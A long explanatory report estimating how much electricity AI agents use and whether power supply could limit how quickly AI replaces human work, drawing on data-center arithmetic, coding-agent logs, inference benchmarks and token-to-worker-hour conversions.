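# Could electricity supply limit how fast AI replaces human labor?

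## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, most of them in data centers, which are buildings that hold thousands of chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Businesses use these systems for work that people are paid to do, such as writing software, preparing accounts and drafting reports. Running the systems takes electricity, and power plants and transmission lines take years to build. If an AI system could do a job as well as a person, could a shortage of electricity still delay its use for that job everywhere?

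Industry leaders already described power as a limit in 2024. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called large language models (the systems behind chatbots) "so power hungry" and said "there's just not enough energy right now" (Gordon and Murray, 2024, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says the race to adopt AI is just getting started*). In April, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said that a shortage of chips had been the big constraint so far and that electricity supply would be crucial in the next year or two (BusinessLive, 2024, *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025*).

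Jassy has said much the same since. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2024 he described the world as "still constrained on power", though The Stack reported that he also mentioned a shortage of motherboards. In his April 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders he wrote that the company's cloud division had added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, expected to double its total by the end of 2027, and still could not serve all the demand. These remarks concern how fast companies can open data centers. Whether power slows the replacement of human labor is a separate question that takes some arithmetic to answer, because the same data centers also train new models and answer idle questions.

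### Power, tokens and agents

Energy is power multiplied by time. A data center that draws 1 gigawatt (GW), or a million kilowatts, uses a million kilowatt-hours (kWh) every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a full year at that rate uses 8.76 billion kWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Developers describe their data centers in gigawatts, but the amount of work a data center does depends on how many kilowatt-hours it uses.

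Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the trained model to produce output. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) write that training can take tens of gigawatt-hours over weeks or months, while inference uses electricity steadily, at a fraction of a watt-hour per query. They estimate that training uses 30 to 40% of AI electricity, a share that declines as inference grows. Only inference does the work of an accountant or programmer, so electricity used for training in a given year is not available to replace labor that year.

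Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Litowitz and colleagues use 0.0005 watt-hours as a mid-range figure for writing one token. At that rate, writing a 3,000-word memo, about 4,000 tokens, takes 2 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in twelve minutes.

Producing a memo that a client would pay for usually takes much more work than writing out the text. An AI agent works through such a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet and checking the results. At each step, the model needs all the text that came before. Most of that text is cached tokens, which the model has already processed and can re-read from memory with a fraction of the computation that new text requires. If an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, it processes 100,000 new tokens and re-reads 4.95 million. An estimate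 of the agent's electricity use will be many times too high if it treats the re-read tokens as new, and too low if it counts only the tokens in the finished memo.

Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare AI with people. A better unit is the worker-hour-equivalent, which is the AI work that produces what a competent person would produce in one hour. It counts only if whoever ordered the work accepts the result. Two thousand of these, or forty a week for fifty weeks, make one full-time-equivalent worker for a year. The energy per worker-hour-equivalent is the electricity, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), that AI uses to complete one, including failed attempts. If an agent uses 0.1 kWh on each attempt at a one-hour task and half of its attempts succeed, the energy per worker-hour-equivalent is 0.2 kWh.

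### From gigawatts to hours of work

With these definitions, a short formula turns the power of data centers into hours of work:

worker-hours per year = P × u × s × 8,760 / e

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Power capacity of AI data centers, in kilowatts | 1,000,000 (1 GW) |
| u | Average utilization: the average draw as a fraction of capacity | 0.7 |
| s | Share of the electricity spent on work that replaces labor | 0.4 |
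| e | Energy per worker-hour-equivalent, in kWh | 0.25 |

In this example, one gigawatt of capacity running at 70% for 8,760 hours uses 6.13 TWh in a year. Of that, 40%, or 2.45 TWh, goes to work that replaces labor. At 0.25 kWh per hour of work, that is enough for 9.8 billion worker-hours, or a year's work for about 5 million full-time-equivalent workers.

The value of 0.25 is a round number for illustration, and the result is inversely proportional to it. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM 5.2 on 220 professional tasks, and their averages work out to about 0.07 kWh per hour of expert time saved. At that figure, the same gigawatt would yield some 35 billion hours. However, P covers a whole building, while the study added up readings from components such as graphics chips, processors and memory, so e has to include cooling before P is divided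 by it.

The share s is harder to estimate than the capacity P because AI providers disclose their usage selectively. If training takes about 35% of the electricity, then s = 0.4 implies that roughly three fifths of inference replaces human labor. That may be too high for a year in which many people use chatbots for homework and recipes, and too low for a data center that a software company rents to run agents all day.

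Other estimates multiply similar quantities but express the result in different units. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) multiplies a civilization's total power by the fraction it can spare for computing and by the computation it gets from each joule, then expresses the product in units of the human brain's processing rate. Litowitz and colleagues express their result in tokens. They estimate that 326 TWh, the top of the projected range for American AI in 2028, would produce 6.5 × 10^17 tokens a year, or 225,000 a day for every person on Earth. Neither unit measures how much of the output an employer would accept in place of an employee's work. Dividing by e accounts for this directly, but makes the whole calculation depend on a quantity that researchers have only begun to measure.

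### How the total grows

If utilization stays the same, the amount of work grows by the product of the growth factors for power, the share, and efficiency. Efficiency here is measured at fixed capability, meaning the same quality of result on the same task. If the energy per task falls to a third, the efficiency factor is 3.

Suppose power for AI grows 20% a year, the share stays constant, and the energy per task falls by two-thirds each year. The amount of work AI can do then multiplies by 1.2 × 1 × 3 = 3.6 each year. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) derives a somewhat slower growth rate for power use, 14.7% a year for all data centers between 2024 and 2030, from the International Energy Agency's main projection. Most of the growth in work comes from efficiency. After three years, the added power alone would allow 73% more work, but combined with a 27-fold gain in efficiency, it allows about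 47 times as much.

Unlike the other factors, the share s cannot exceed 1. If s rose from 0.4 to 0.5 in one year, the work would grow 4.5 times that year instead of 3.6 times. But starting from 0.4, increases in s can multiply the work by at most 2.5 in total.

The value of s can also fall. When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described this for coal in 1865. More efficient steam engines made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it, and England's consumption rose sharply. If cheaper inference mostly attracts uses that replace nobody's labor, such as entertainment, s falls and part of the efficiency gain doesn't go toward replacing labor. The threefold fall in e also holds only for the same tasks. If a firm spends its savings on a larger model and harder tasks, its energy use per hour of work may hardly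 change.

### How many hours people work

In October 2026, 163.6 million people in the United States were employed, and the average paid week on private payrolls was 34.4 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Over 52 weeks, that is about 1,790 hours per worker, or roughly 290 billion hours for the whole workforce. The total is approximate because the 34.4-hour average includes paid holidays and sick leave and excludes government employees, farm workers and many of the self-employed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the Labor Department lowered its payroll figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but these changes are too small to affect this estimate.

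The International Labour Organization projects a global unemployment rate of 4.9% in 2026, or about 186 million people (UN News, 2026). Those figures imply a labor force of about 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have work. At the conventional 2,000 hours each, they work about 7.2 trillion hours a year. This convention is cruder for the world than for the United States, because the world's workers include both part-time clerks and people who work small farms from dawn to dusk.

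The 9.8 billion hours from the one-gigawatt example are therefore about 3% of American working hours and a little over 0.1% of the world's. Both totals include nursing, bricklaying and cooking, which a data center cannot do by itself. Robots that might do this work would need their own electricity, which e does not include.

### What makes a limit binding

A binding constraint is the limit that sets the pace, so relaxing any other limit changes nothing. Suppose the available power would support 9.8 billion hours of AI work in a year, but companies have only enough chips for 5 billion. They get 5 billion hours, and building another power plant adds none. If chip deliveries then double, power becomes the binding constraint, and any further chips go unused. Musk described such a switch in April 2024. The binding constraint could also be how well AI systems can do the work, or how quickly employers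 hand it over.

The gap between the tokens people used in 2024 and the tokens AI's electricity could have supported is weak evidence that hardware deployment was the limit that year. Litowitz and colleagues draw that conclusion because people used an estimated 125 tokens per person per day, while American AI electricity could have supported 44,500. But the larger number is based on the 65 TWh that AI systems consumed that year, so that electricity was not left unused for lack of chips. Something else must explain the gap, such as training, AI that produces no text, tokens missing from the estimate, or energy use per token well above what they assumed. Their conclusion may still be right, and it matches Musk's account of the period before April 2024.

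A power shortage is much more likely to hold AI back by delaying when data centers can get electricity than by making electricity too expensive to use. In tests by Zeinali and colleagues, GLM 5.2 produced work worth an average of $74 per task, valued at the wages of the experts it matched, and used 0.12 kWh per task. That is about one cent of electricity at the 7 to 8 cents per kWh that Litowitz and colleagues give for American industry. The full cost of running the model was around $2 per task. Even if the price of electricity rose a hundredfold, the work would still be worth far more than it cost to produce.

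Those dates depend on the grid. A data center requesting tens of megawatts or more counts as a large load and may have to join an interconnection queue, the list of power plants and large customers waiting for a grid operator to study their connections and approve them. Some developers avoid the wait by building on-site power, which supplies the data center directly instead of through the public grid.

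A queue can slow AI's replacement of human labor without limiting how much work AI eventually does. Electricity would limit the eventual amount only if the world could never generate enough for AI to do some large share of human work. Sharma's calculation points against that, since even today's energy supply could support far more machine cognition than humanity uses. He thinks engineering choices that nobody has yet made will determine whether energy or hardware efficiency becomes the constraint over the next decade. Jassy's complaint is compatible with this, because a country can have ample electricity in total and still take four years to connect a particular building.

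How long electricity could limit the speed of replacement depends on how fast AI's power supply and energy efficiency grow. Suppose AI must do ten times as much work as it does now to take over some set of jobs. If its power supply grows 20% a year and efficiency stays fixed, reaching that level takes between twelve and thirteen years. If the energy used per task also falls by two-thirds each year, it takes less than two.

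*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which extends a model of economic growth under automation, has the same structure with computation in place of electricity. In its worked example, replacing an hour of human thinking takes 10^14 arithmetic operations, there are a billion such hours to replace, and the world starts with a tenth of the computing capacity needed. Capacity grows about 22% a year and becomes sufficient after roughly eleven and a half years. Physical work needs more computation, so replacing it takes until about year 100, when labor's share of income reaches zero. Slower growth in capacity would delay full automation but not prevent it. The example holds the computation needed per hour of work constant, so these dates would come sooner if that amount fell.

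## How much electricity an AI agent uses while it works

Estimating the energy per worker-hour-equivalent starts with the electricity an agent uses while it runs. The companies with the most capable models disclose little about this use. Google has published a figure for chat prompts, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published nothing per prompt or per token. Outsiders have estimated agents' electricity use in two ways. Some multiply the token counts from their own agent sessions by an estimate of the energy per token. Others replay recorded sessions on a set of chips, add agents until the system becomes too slow, and divide the power it draws by the number of agents.

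### Reading, writing and re-reading

A language model produces an answer in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens together, work out how each one relates to those before it, and save the results in a key-value (KV) cache. During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time and reads from the cache for each new token. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX Articles*, prefill depends mostly on how fast the chips can calculate, while decode depends on how fast they can fetch data from memory.

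An output token takes more electricity than an input token because much of the chip's calculating capacity sits idle during decode. The size of the gap is uncertain. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the sustainability software company Watershed, uses a ratio of three to one. The software developer Simon Couch uses five to one in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) because Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input. He also mentions an analysis in which an output token takes about fifteen times as much computation as an input token for prompts of a few thousand tokens.

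An agent adds a third kind of work, re-reading its cached tokens at every step. Loading them from the KV cache avoids repeating the prefill but still uses some electricity. The server has to keep the cache in the fast memory beside the chip or fetch it from slower memory or disk, and the model reads the whole cache again for every token it generates.

The research group Epoch AI, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), worked through the numbers for a short chat question to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model:

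1. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, and that each parameter takes two arithmetic operations. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 10^14 operations.
2. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed the answer would take a tenth of a second.
3. Chips reach only about 10% of that speed during inference, because they spend so much time waiting for memory. The answer therefore takes about one second of one chip's time.
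4. The chip and its share of the server and building can draw up to 1,500 watts, and draw about 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 watt-hours (Wh).

The chip is rated at 700 watts, less than half of the 1,500 watts. A standard server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also holds ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Cooling and power conversion add another 10 to 20%. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness, a data center's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 1.10 for the largest cloud companies and 1.56 as the global average. Providers also keep spare chips running for busy hours, which many outside estimates leave out.

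Epoch AI's estimate for the same answer rises to 2.5 Wh with 10,000 input tokens and to almost 40 Wh with 100,000. During prefill, the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so in a standard design that work grows with the square of the input length. The 40 Wh estimate may be too high, since Google was already handling inputs of a million tokens or more and had almost certainly found a more efficient way to process them.

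### Why serving many users together saves electricity

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. SemiAnalysis puts this at about 21 gigabytes per token for GLM-5, an open model, when the chip serves one user at a time. If the chip generates the next token for many users in the same pass, which engineers call batching, it does much of the fetching and other fixed work only once for all of them.

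Batching makes each user wait longer for each token. In one configuration SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. If the chip drew the same power at both speeds, each token would take about thirty times as much electricity at the faster one. A long-running agent that nobody is watching can use the slower setting, which takes less electricity per token. Some providers also charge more for faster modes, which use more electricity per token.

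Tests that run requests one at a time instead of in batches produce energy figures that are far too high for commercial services. Epoch AI traces one well-known estimate, about 4 Wh per query for the research model BLOOM, to a system that handled 558 requests an hour one at a time. The Microsoft study *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) found that prominent estimates of this kind overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* (Bistline) compared several methods of estimating emissions from an imaginary company's AI use. A common benchmark that runs requests one at a time gave 54 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, while the most detailed data available gave 3 to 4 tonnes.

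### What a chat question uses

Four recent figures for an ordinary chat question lie close together, though they do not all cover the same equipment.

| Source | Energy per question | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for Gemini | 0.24 Wh | Google's own measurement: chips, host computers, idle capacity and cooling |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh | A number in a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, without details |
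| Epoch AI, for GPT-4o | About 0.3 Wh | A calculation for 500 tokens of output: chips, servers and building |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh (middle half of estimates: 0.16 to 0.60) | A calculation for large models in large-scale commercial use |

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the only one that is based on a company's own measurements and comes with a description of what it includes, but it is typical only in a narrow sense. Couch explains that Google's researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each Gemini model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Google did not say how many tokens such a prompt contains.

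At these rates, chat uses little electricity. Epoch AI multiplied its per-message figure by the billion messages that ChatGPT users sent each day and got about 12.5 megawatts, an eightieth of what the one-gigawatt data center in the earlier example uses. The older, widely repeated estimate of 3 Wh per question assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, much more than people usually exchange with a chatbot.

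Agents normally have these longer exchanges. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and agent queries take more than ten times the energy of an ordinary question, because they generate more tokens and a chip can serve fewer of them at once. If 10% of a service's daily requests were long reasoning queries, its electricity use would more than double.

### Two logs of coding agents

Couch published the first detailed record of how much electricity an agent session uses, based on his work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program saves the token counts for every call to the model. Before he types anything, the context holds about 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. When he asks the agent to get to know a project, the model sends requests to list files, his laptop runs them and returns the results, and the model sends more requests. One short message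 can set off five or ten large queries.

His median session had 24 calls. Five were messages he typed, and 19 returned tool results. The session used 592,439 tokens and, he estimates, 41 Wh, about 138 times as much electricity as a typical chat question. He usually programs for a few hours a day with two or three agents running at once. His median day came to 1.3 kWh, from tokens that would cost 15 to 20 dollars at Anthropic's prices.

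The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found much higher use in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). Between May 31 and July 25, 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. These led to just over 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens and used an estimated 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. He used 3.0 kWh on an average day and 11 kWh on the heaviest, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographic analysis. At the chat rate, the same prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh in total.

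Much of the difference between the two men's figures comes from how long their sessions ran. Couch's median session averaged about 25,000 tokens per call, while Hausfather's calls averaged about 230,000. Hausfather's median session took around ten million tokens over more than a hundred calls, including calls by sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do parts of the job. He describes himself as a much heavier user than most people, so neither log gives a rate for office workers in general. Zeinali and colleagues' figure of 0.12 kWh per professional task lies between the median sessions of Couch (0.04 kWh) and Hausfather (about 0.6 kWh).

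The token counts themselves are reliable. Claude Code writes the same usage record several times for each call, so Hausfather and Couch both removed the duplicates. Otherwise, Hausfather's total would have been about 2.2 times too high. Couch also checked his count by calculating what a month of tokens should cost. He got $481, within a dollar of the figure from a separate cost-tracking tool.

### Energy per million tokens

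Couch's log works out to 69 Wh per million tokens (41 Wh for 0.592 million), and Hausfather's to 53 Wh per million (170 kWh for 3,200 million). Both figures are several times lower than the energy needed to process a million tokens of new text, because most of the tokens were cached. In Hausfather's log, 96% of the tokens were cache reads, about 3.6% were new context, and only about 0.4% were output.

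His central estimate uses the factors in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*: 320 Wh per million input tokens, 960 Wh per million output tokens, and 10% extra for the building. The white paper gives no factor for cached tokens, so he assumed that a cache read takes 10% of the energy of new input, or 32 Wh per million. An average million tokens from his log then works out as follows:

- Cache reads: 0.96 × 32 = 30.7 Wh
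- New context: 0.036 × 320 = 11.5 Wh
- Output: 0.004 × 960 = 3.8 Wh

These add up to 46 Wh, or 51 Wh with the building included. Two-thirds of it comes from the cache reads, the only part of the calculation with no published measurement. Hausfather took the 10% from Anthropic's price list, which charges a tenth as much for cached input as for new input, and tried 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits. The table gives the total for each value and for a service without caching.

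| Energy of a cache read, relative to new input | Wh per million tokens | Total for eight weeks | Cache reads' share of the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 65 kWh | 17% |
| 10% | 51 | 162 kWh | 67% |
| 25% | 101 | 324 kWh | 83% |
| 100% (no caching) | 355 | 1,135 kWh | 95% |

The first three totals nearly match Hausfather's published 70, 170 and 330 kWh, and the differences come from rounding the token shares. His whole range therefore reflects this one assumption.

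The factors for input and output are uncertain too. Watershed's researchers derived them from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming that the prompt and answer together contained about 500 tokens. If they had assumed 1,000, every factor and Hausfather's total would be half as large. Google's figure already includes cooling, so adding 10% for the building appears to count that overhead twice. On the other hand, according to the white paper, constant factors tend to understate the energy used by agents with long contexts, because each output token takes more work when the context is longer.

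Couch instead took Epoch AI's 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 input tokens and split it between input and output according to Anthropic's prices. This gave 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He counted cache reads, which are priced at a tenth of input, at 39 Wh per million. He chose the longest query to be pessimistic. Using the 10,000-token query would have roughly halved all his factors and reduced his median session to about 21 Wh. Couch's original factors give about 63 Wh per million tokens for Hausfather's mix.

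The agreement between the two estimates is only modest support for 50 to 70 Wh, because both rely on the same price list for cached tokens, and Couch points out that prices reflect business strategy as well as cost. He also made a rough check against Anthropic's total power. His use works out to about 75 Wh per dollar, and at that rate the company's revenue of around 10 billion dollars a year would require about 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate, had suggested that Anthropic's inference used more than 80 megawatts. Because 80 megawatts is a minimum, the check makes it unlikely that Couch's figure is far too high, but the true figure could be considerably higher.

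The electricity savings from cache reads also depend on the server still having the cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis test that replays real Claude Code sessions, measured how often it does. With 384 sessions running at once on a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips, fast memory supplied 91% of the input from cache. On a server with older B200 chips, which have less memory, fast memory supplied 73% with about half as many sessions, and ordinary memory supplied nearly another 20%.

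Another set-up that Quilici and colleagues tested had a cache hit rate of only 28.8% when 96% was possible. Each of four groups of chips kept its own part of the cache, and a session that came back to the wrong group had to start its prefill again. At that hit rate, Watershed's factors give about 260 Wh per million tokens, five times the central estimate. Providers try to prevent this by sending each request to the chips that already hold its context. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) lists this among several methods for NVIDIA's systems.

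### Agents per megawatt

Measuring the hardware directly avoids guessing the energy of a cache read. The testing company Artificial Analysis began doing this in June 2026 with a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf, described in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The company recorded agents fixing problems in public code repositories, and the benchmark replays those sessions on the system being tested. Sessions run for up to 200 turns, and the input for each call ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with an average of 27,000. After each tool call the replay pauses, typically for about a second, to simulate the tool's running time.

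At launch, Artificial Analysis kept adding agents until the system missed one of two targets. Three-quarters of the requests had to reach a set output speed, and 95% had to begin their answers within a set number of seconds. It then divided the largest number of agents the system could run while meeting both targets by the power the chips drew.

The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that one megawatt can run 61,400 agents on its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, and 2,600 on the previous generation's H200. That is about 16 watts per agent on the GB300 and 385 watts on the H200. Both results are for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro running at 30 or more tokens a second.

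NVIDIA lists speed targets of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis' launch announcement lists 20, 60 and 180 for the same model. The difference affects the result because a system can serve more agents when each may run more slowly. The live leaderboard doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because Artificial Analysis no longer uses fixed targets for its main result. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it now plots a system's total tokens per second per megawatt against the speed each agent gets. The leaderboard also opens with a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 61,400 figure is best read as a June 2026 result at 30 tokens a second.

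These results cover only the power used by the chips and their attached memory, not by the ordinary processors, network and cooling. In Epoch AI's figures for the H100, including these brings the total to about twice the chip's rated power. At that ratio, 16 watts per agent would become about 35, and 385 would become about 800. The benchmark also leaves out the electricity for running tools, such as compiling or testing a program.

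A single open model doing recorded coding work may not represent other models or other jobs. In that work, pauses for tools last at most five seconds, whereas a real agent may wait minutes for a test to finish or hours for a person to reply, and the chips can serve other requests in the meantime. One person's work may also occupy several agents at once, as it did on Hausfather's heaviest day.

The gap between the two chips is uncertain because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and says it may have more room to improve as a result. In August 2026, NVIDIA published a comparison on the AgentX test, which uses longer sessions and counts the power capacity that an operator must set aside. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 processed up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200, compared with 24 times as many agents per megawatt in AA-AgentPerf.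 With Kimi K3, a larger open model, the advantage was up to 80 times. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, has more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on agent work.

The benchmark also gives a rough figure for energy per million tokens, which can be compared with the logs. If a model call and the tool pause after it take 20 seconds, an agent makes 180 calls an hour. At 27,000 input tokens per call, it processes about 4.9 million tokens an hour. The GB300's 16 watts per agent then come to about 3 Wh per million tokens, and the H200's 385 watts to about 79 Wh. Doubling these figures to account for the rest of the server and the building gives about 7 Wh for the GB300 and 160 Wh for the H200. If a call and pause take only 10 seconds, all of these energy figures halve.

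The 50 to 70 Wh from the logs falls between these two results. Couch's factors come from an estimate for the H100, a chip of the same generation as the H200, so they are a poor guide to what a newer chip can do. The benchmark probably understates the electricity that commercial services use, because it keeps the chips fully loaded, while a provider has quiet hours and a mix of old and new equipment. Anthropic's models may also need more computation per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses about 49 billion parameters for each token, half of what Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o.

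A provider serving a model of this size on well-tuned GB300 racks could plausibly use less than 10 Wh per million tokens, while one using older chips could use more than 100 Wh. Multiplying either figure by the number of tokens, in millions, that an agent needs to match an hour of human work gives the energy per worker-hour-equivalent.

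## How much AI work matches an hour of human work

Converting tokens to hours of human work requires a measure that applies to both people and AI systems. Researchers and bloggers have tried the speed of human thought, the time people take to finish a set task, the wages they would have earned, and the time a chip spends on the work.

### Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks AI could already do. It first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI could generate each day.

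1. **From the chips.** Press reports suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 44% of it for inference, or 480,000 chips. Running at 5 to 30% of full speed, these do about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. The result is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
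2. **From the users.** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed that software developers who pay for direct access to the model added a quarter as much, for a total of 20 trillion.

Mixing the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

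Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens match a human workday. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 182,400 words in eight hours, which is about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers. This assumes that one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, but the ratio varies by task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

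The other conversion uses the time people take to complete tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes human professionals. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used these times to estimate the longest tasks that each AI model could finish in half of its attempts, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. The same times can convert tokens into hours. If a person needs an hour to fix a program and a model needs 500,000 tokens, then 500,000 tokens match an hour of human work.

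GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a one-hour METR task. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Combining both conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The upper end of that interval is 750 times the lower end. A third method, which compares OpenAI's computing power with an estimate of the brain's, gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is 70 times 100,000. Epoch AI called the exercise speculative and warned that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because the count covers only tasks the model can do.

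### From chat answers to agent sessions

In 2025, OpenAI's service mostly answered chat messages. Agents have since changed the mix of input and output tokens. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a typical agent request has 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 the model writes. The article estimates demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, or 17 to 350 trillion a day, growing roughly tenfold a year. The figure of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI is therefore probably far too low by now.

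The best public data on tokens for office work come from SemiAnalysis, whose staff use Claude Code every day to turn spreadsheets into dashboards, draw charts, build financial models and analyze company earnings. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture* that the model processes about 300 input tokens for every output token, and that more than 90% of the input comes from the cache. They estimate that Claude Opus 4.7 costs $0.99 per million tokens once caching is included. List prices give nearly the same figure. If 91% of the input is cached, a million tokens cost about $0.45 for cached input, $0.45 for new input and $0.08 for output.

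Their examples compare the token cost of real tasks with the cost of an employee doing them. On a rough reading, eight hours of an analyst's work takes 7 to 30 million tokens, which cost $7 to $30. Only 3,000 to 12,000 tokens per hour of work are output. Epoch AI's conversion uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour and prices them all as output. The difference may arise because programming requires much more written reasoning than analysis does, or because GPT-5's count includes tokens it only read. A figure for tokens per hour of work can be wrong by a factor of ten or more if it does not specify which tokens it counts.

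The analyst tasks may also be favorable examples, since SemiAnalysis chose them to show that AI pays for itself. The company uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 240 million per working day. If 7 to 30 million tokens did a day of an analyst's work, every employee would be getting the work of 8 to 34 extra analysts. More likely, a large part of the tokens goes to failed attempts and to work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Nishball and colleagues write that some of these tasks were impossible for them before. A few employees also account for much of the total, with some using more than 100 billion tokens a month.

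Other companies use far less. SemiAnalysis found that a large American aerospace manufacturer limits each employee to $250 of AI use a month, and one of the world's largest drug companies sets its limit at $500 per employee. At $1 per million tokens, these limits allow about 12 to 24 million tokens per working day, roughly what AI needs to do one day of an analyst's work.

### Chip-hours per expert hour

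*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, converts human hours directly into chip time, without counting tokens. In METR's study, about $80 of model use at list prices matched 13 hours of human work, or about $6 an hour. Renting an H100 chip from Amazon's cloud service cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of expert work corresponds to about half an hour on an H100. At the 1,050 watts that Epoch AI assumes for a chip and its share of the server and building, that half hour uses about 0.5 kWh.

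This method treats the price of tokens as the cost of running the chips, which introduces two errors in opposite directions. Model companies keep part of the price as margin, so they use less chip time than $6 would buy. According to Nishball and colleagues, Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% within months. Model companies also pay less for a chip than Amazon's retail customers do, so each dollar buys them more chip time.

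*Compute as People* also quotes results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which METR compared agents with human experts. An eight-hour agent run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. It cost about $123, while the experts were paid about $1,855 on average. The token total is close to the top of the range for analysts, although the work was quite different. The researchers noted that proper caching could have made the runs much cheaper. These figures compare only costs, since an agent may not produce what an expert does in eight hours.

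An agent's running time is generally a poor measure of how much work it does, because its speed relative to a person's depends on the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post, models a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week and draws about 650 watts, including cooling. At human speed, the agent would use 0.65 kWh to do an hour of human work. The post estimates that agents produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people, which would cut the figure to between 0.0065 and 0.065 kWh. When agents click through ordinary desktop software, they work no faster than people and need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

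*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) also found in experiments that agents took 88% less time than people on the same tasks. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while running the agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on which of two models they used. The paper presents these savings as possible when agents' work is good enough, and notes that people may still have to check it.

### Failed attempts and human review

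If failed attempts use as much electricity as successful ones and produce nothing useful, the energy per accepted result is the energy per attempt divided by the success rate.

The best recent success rates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's own researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October finished, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed three-quarters of the time at complex code for running models.

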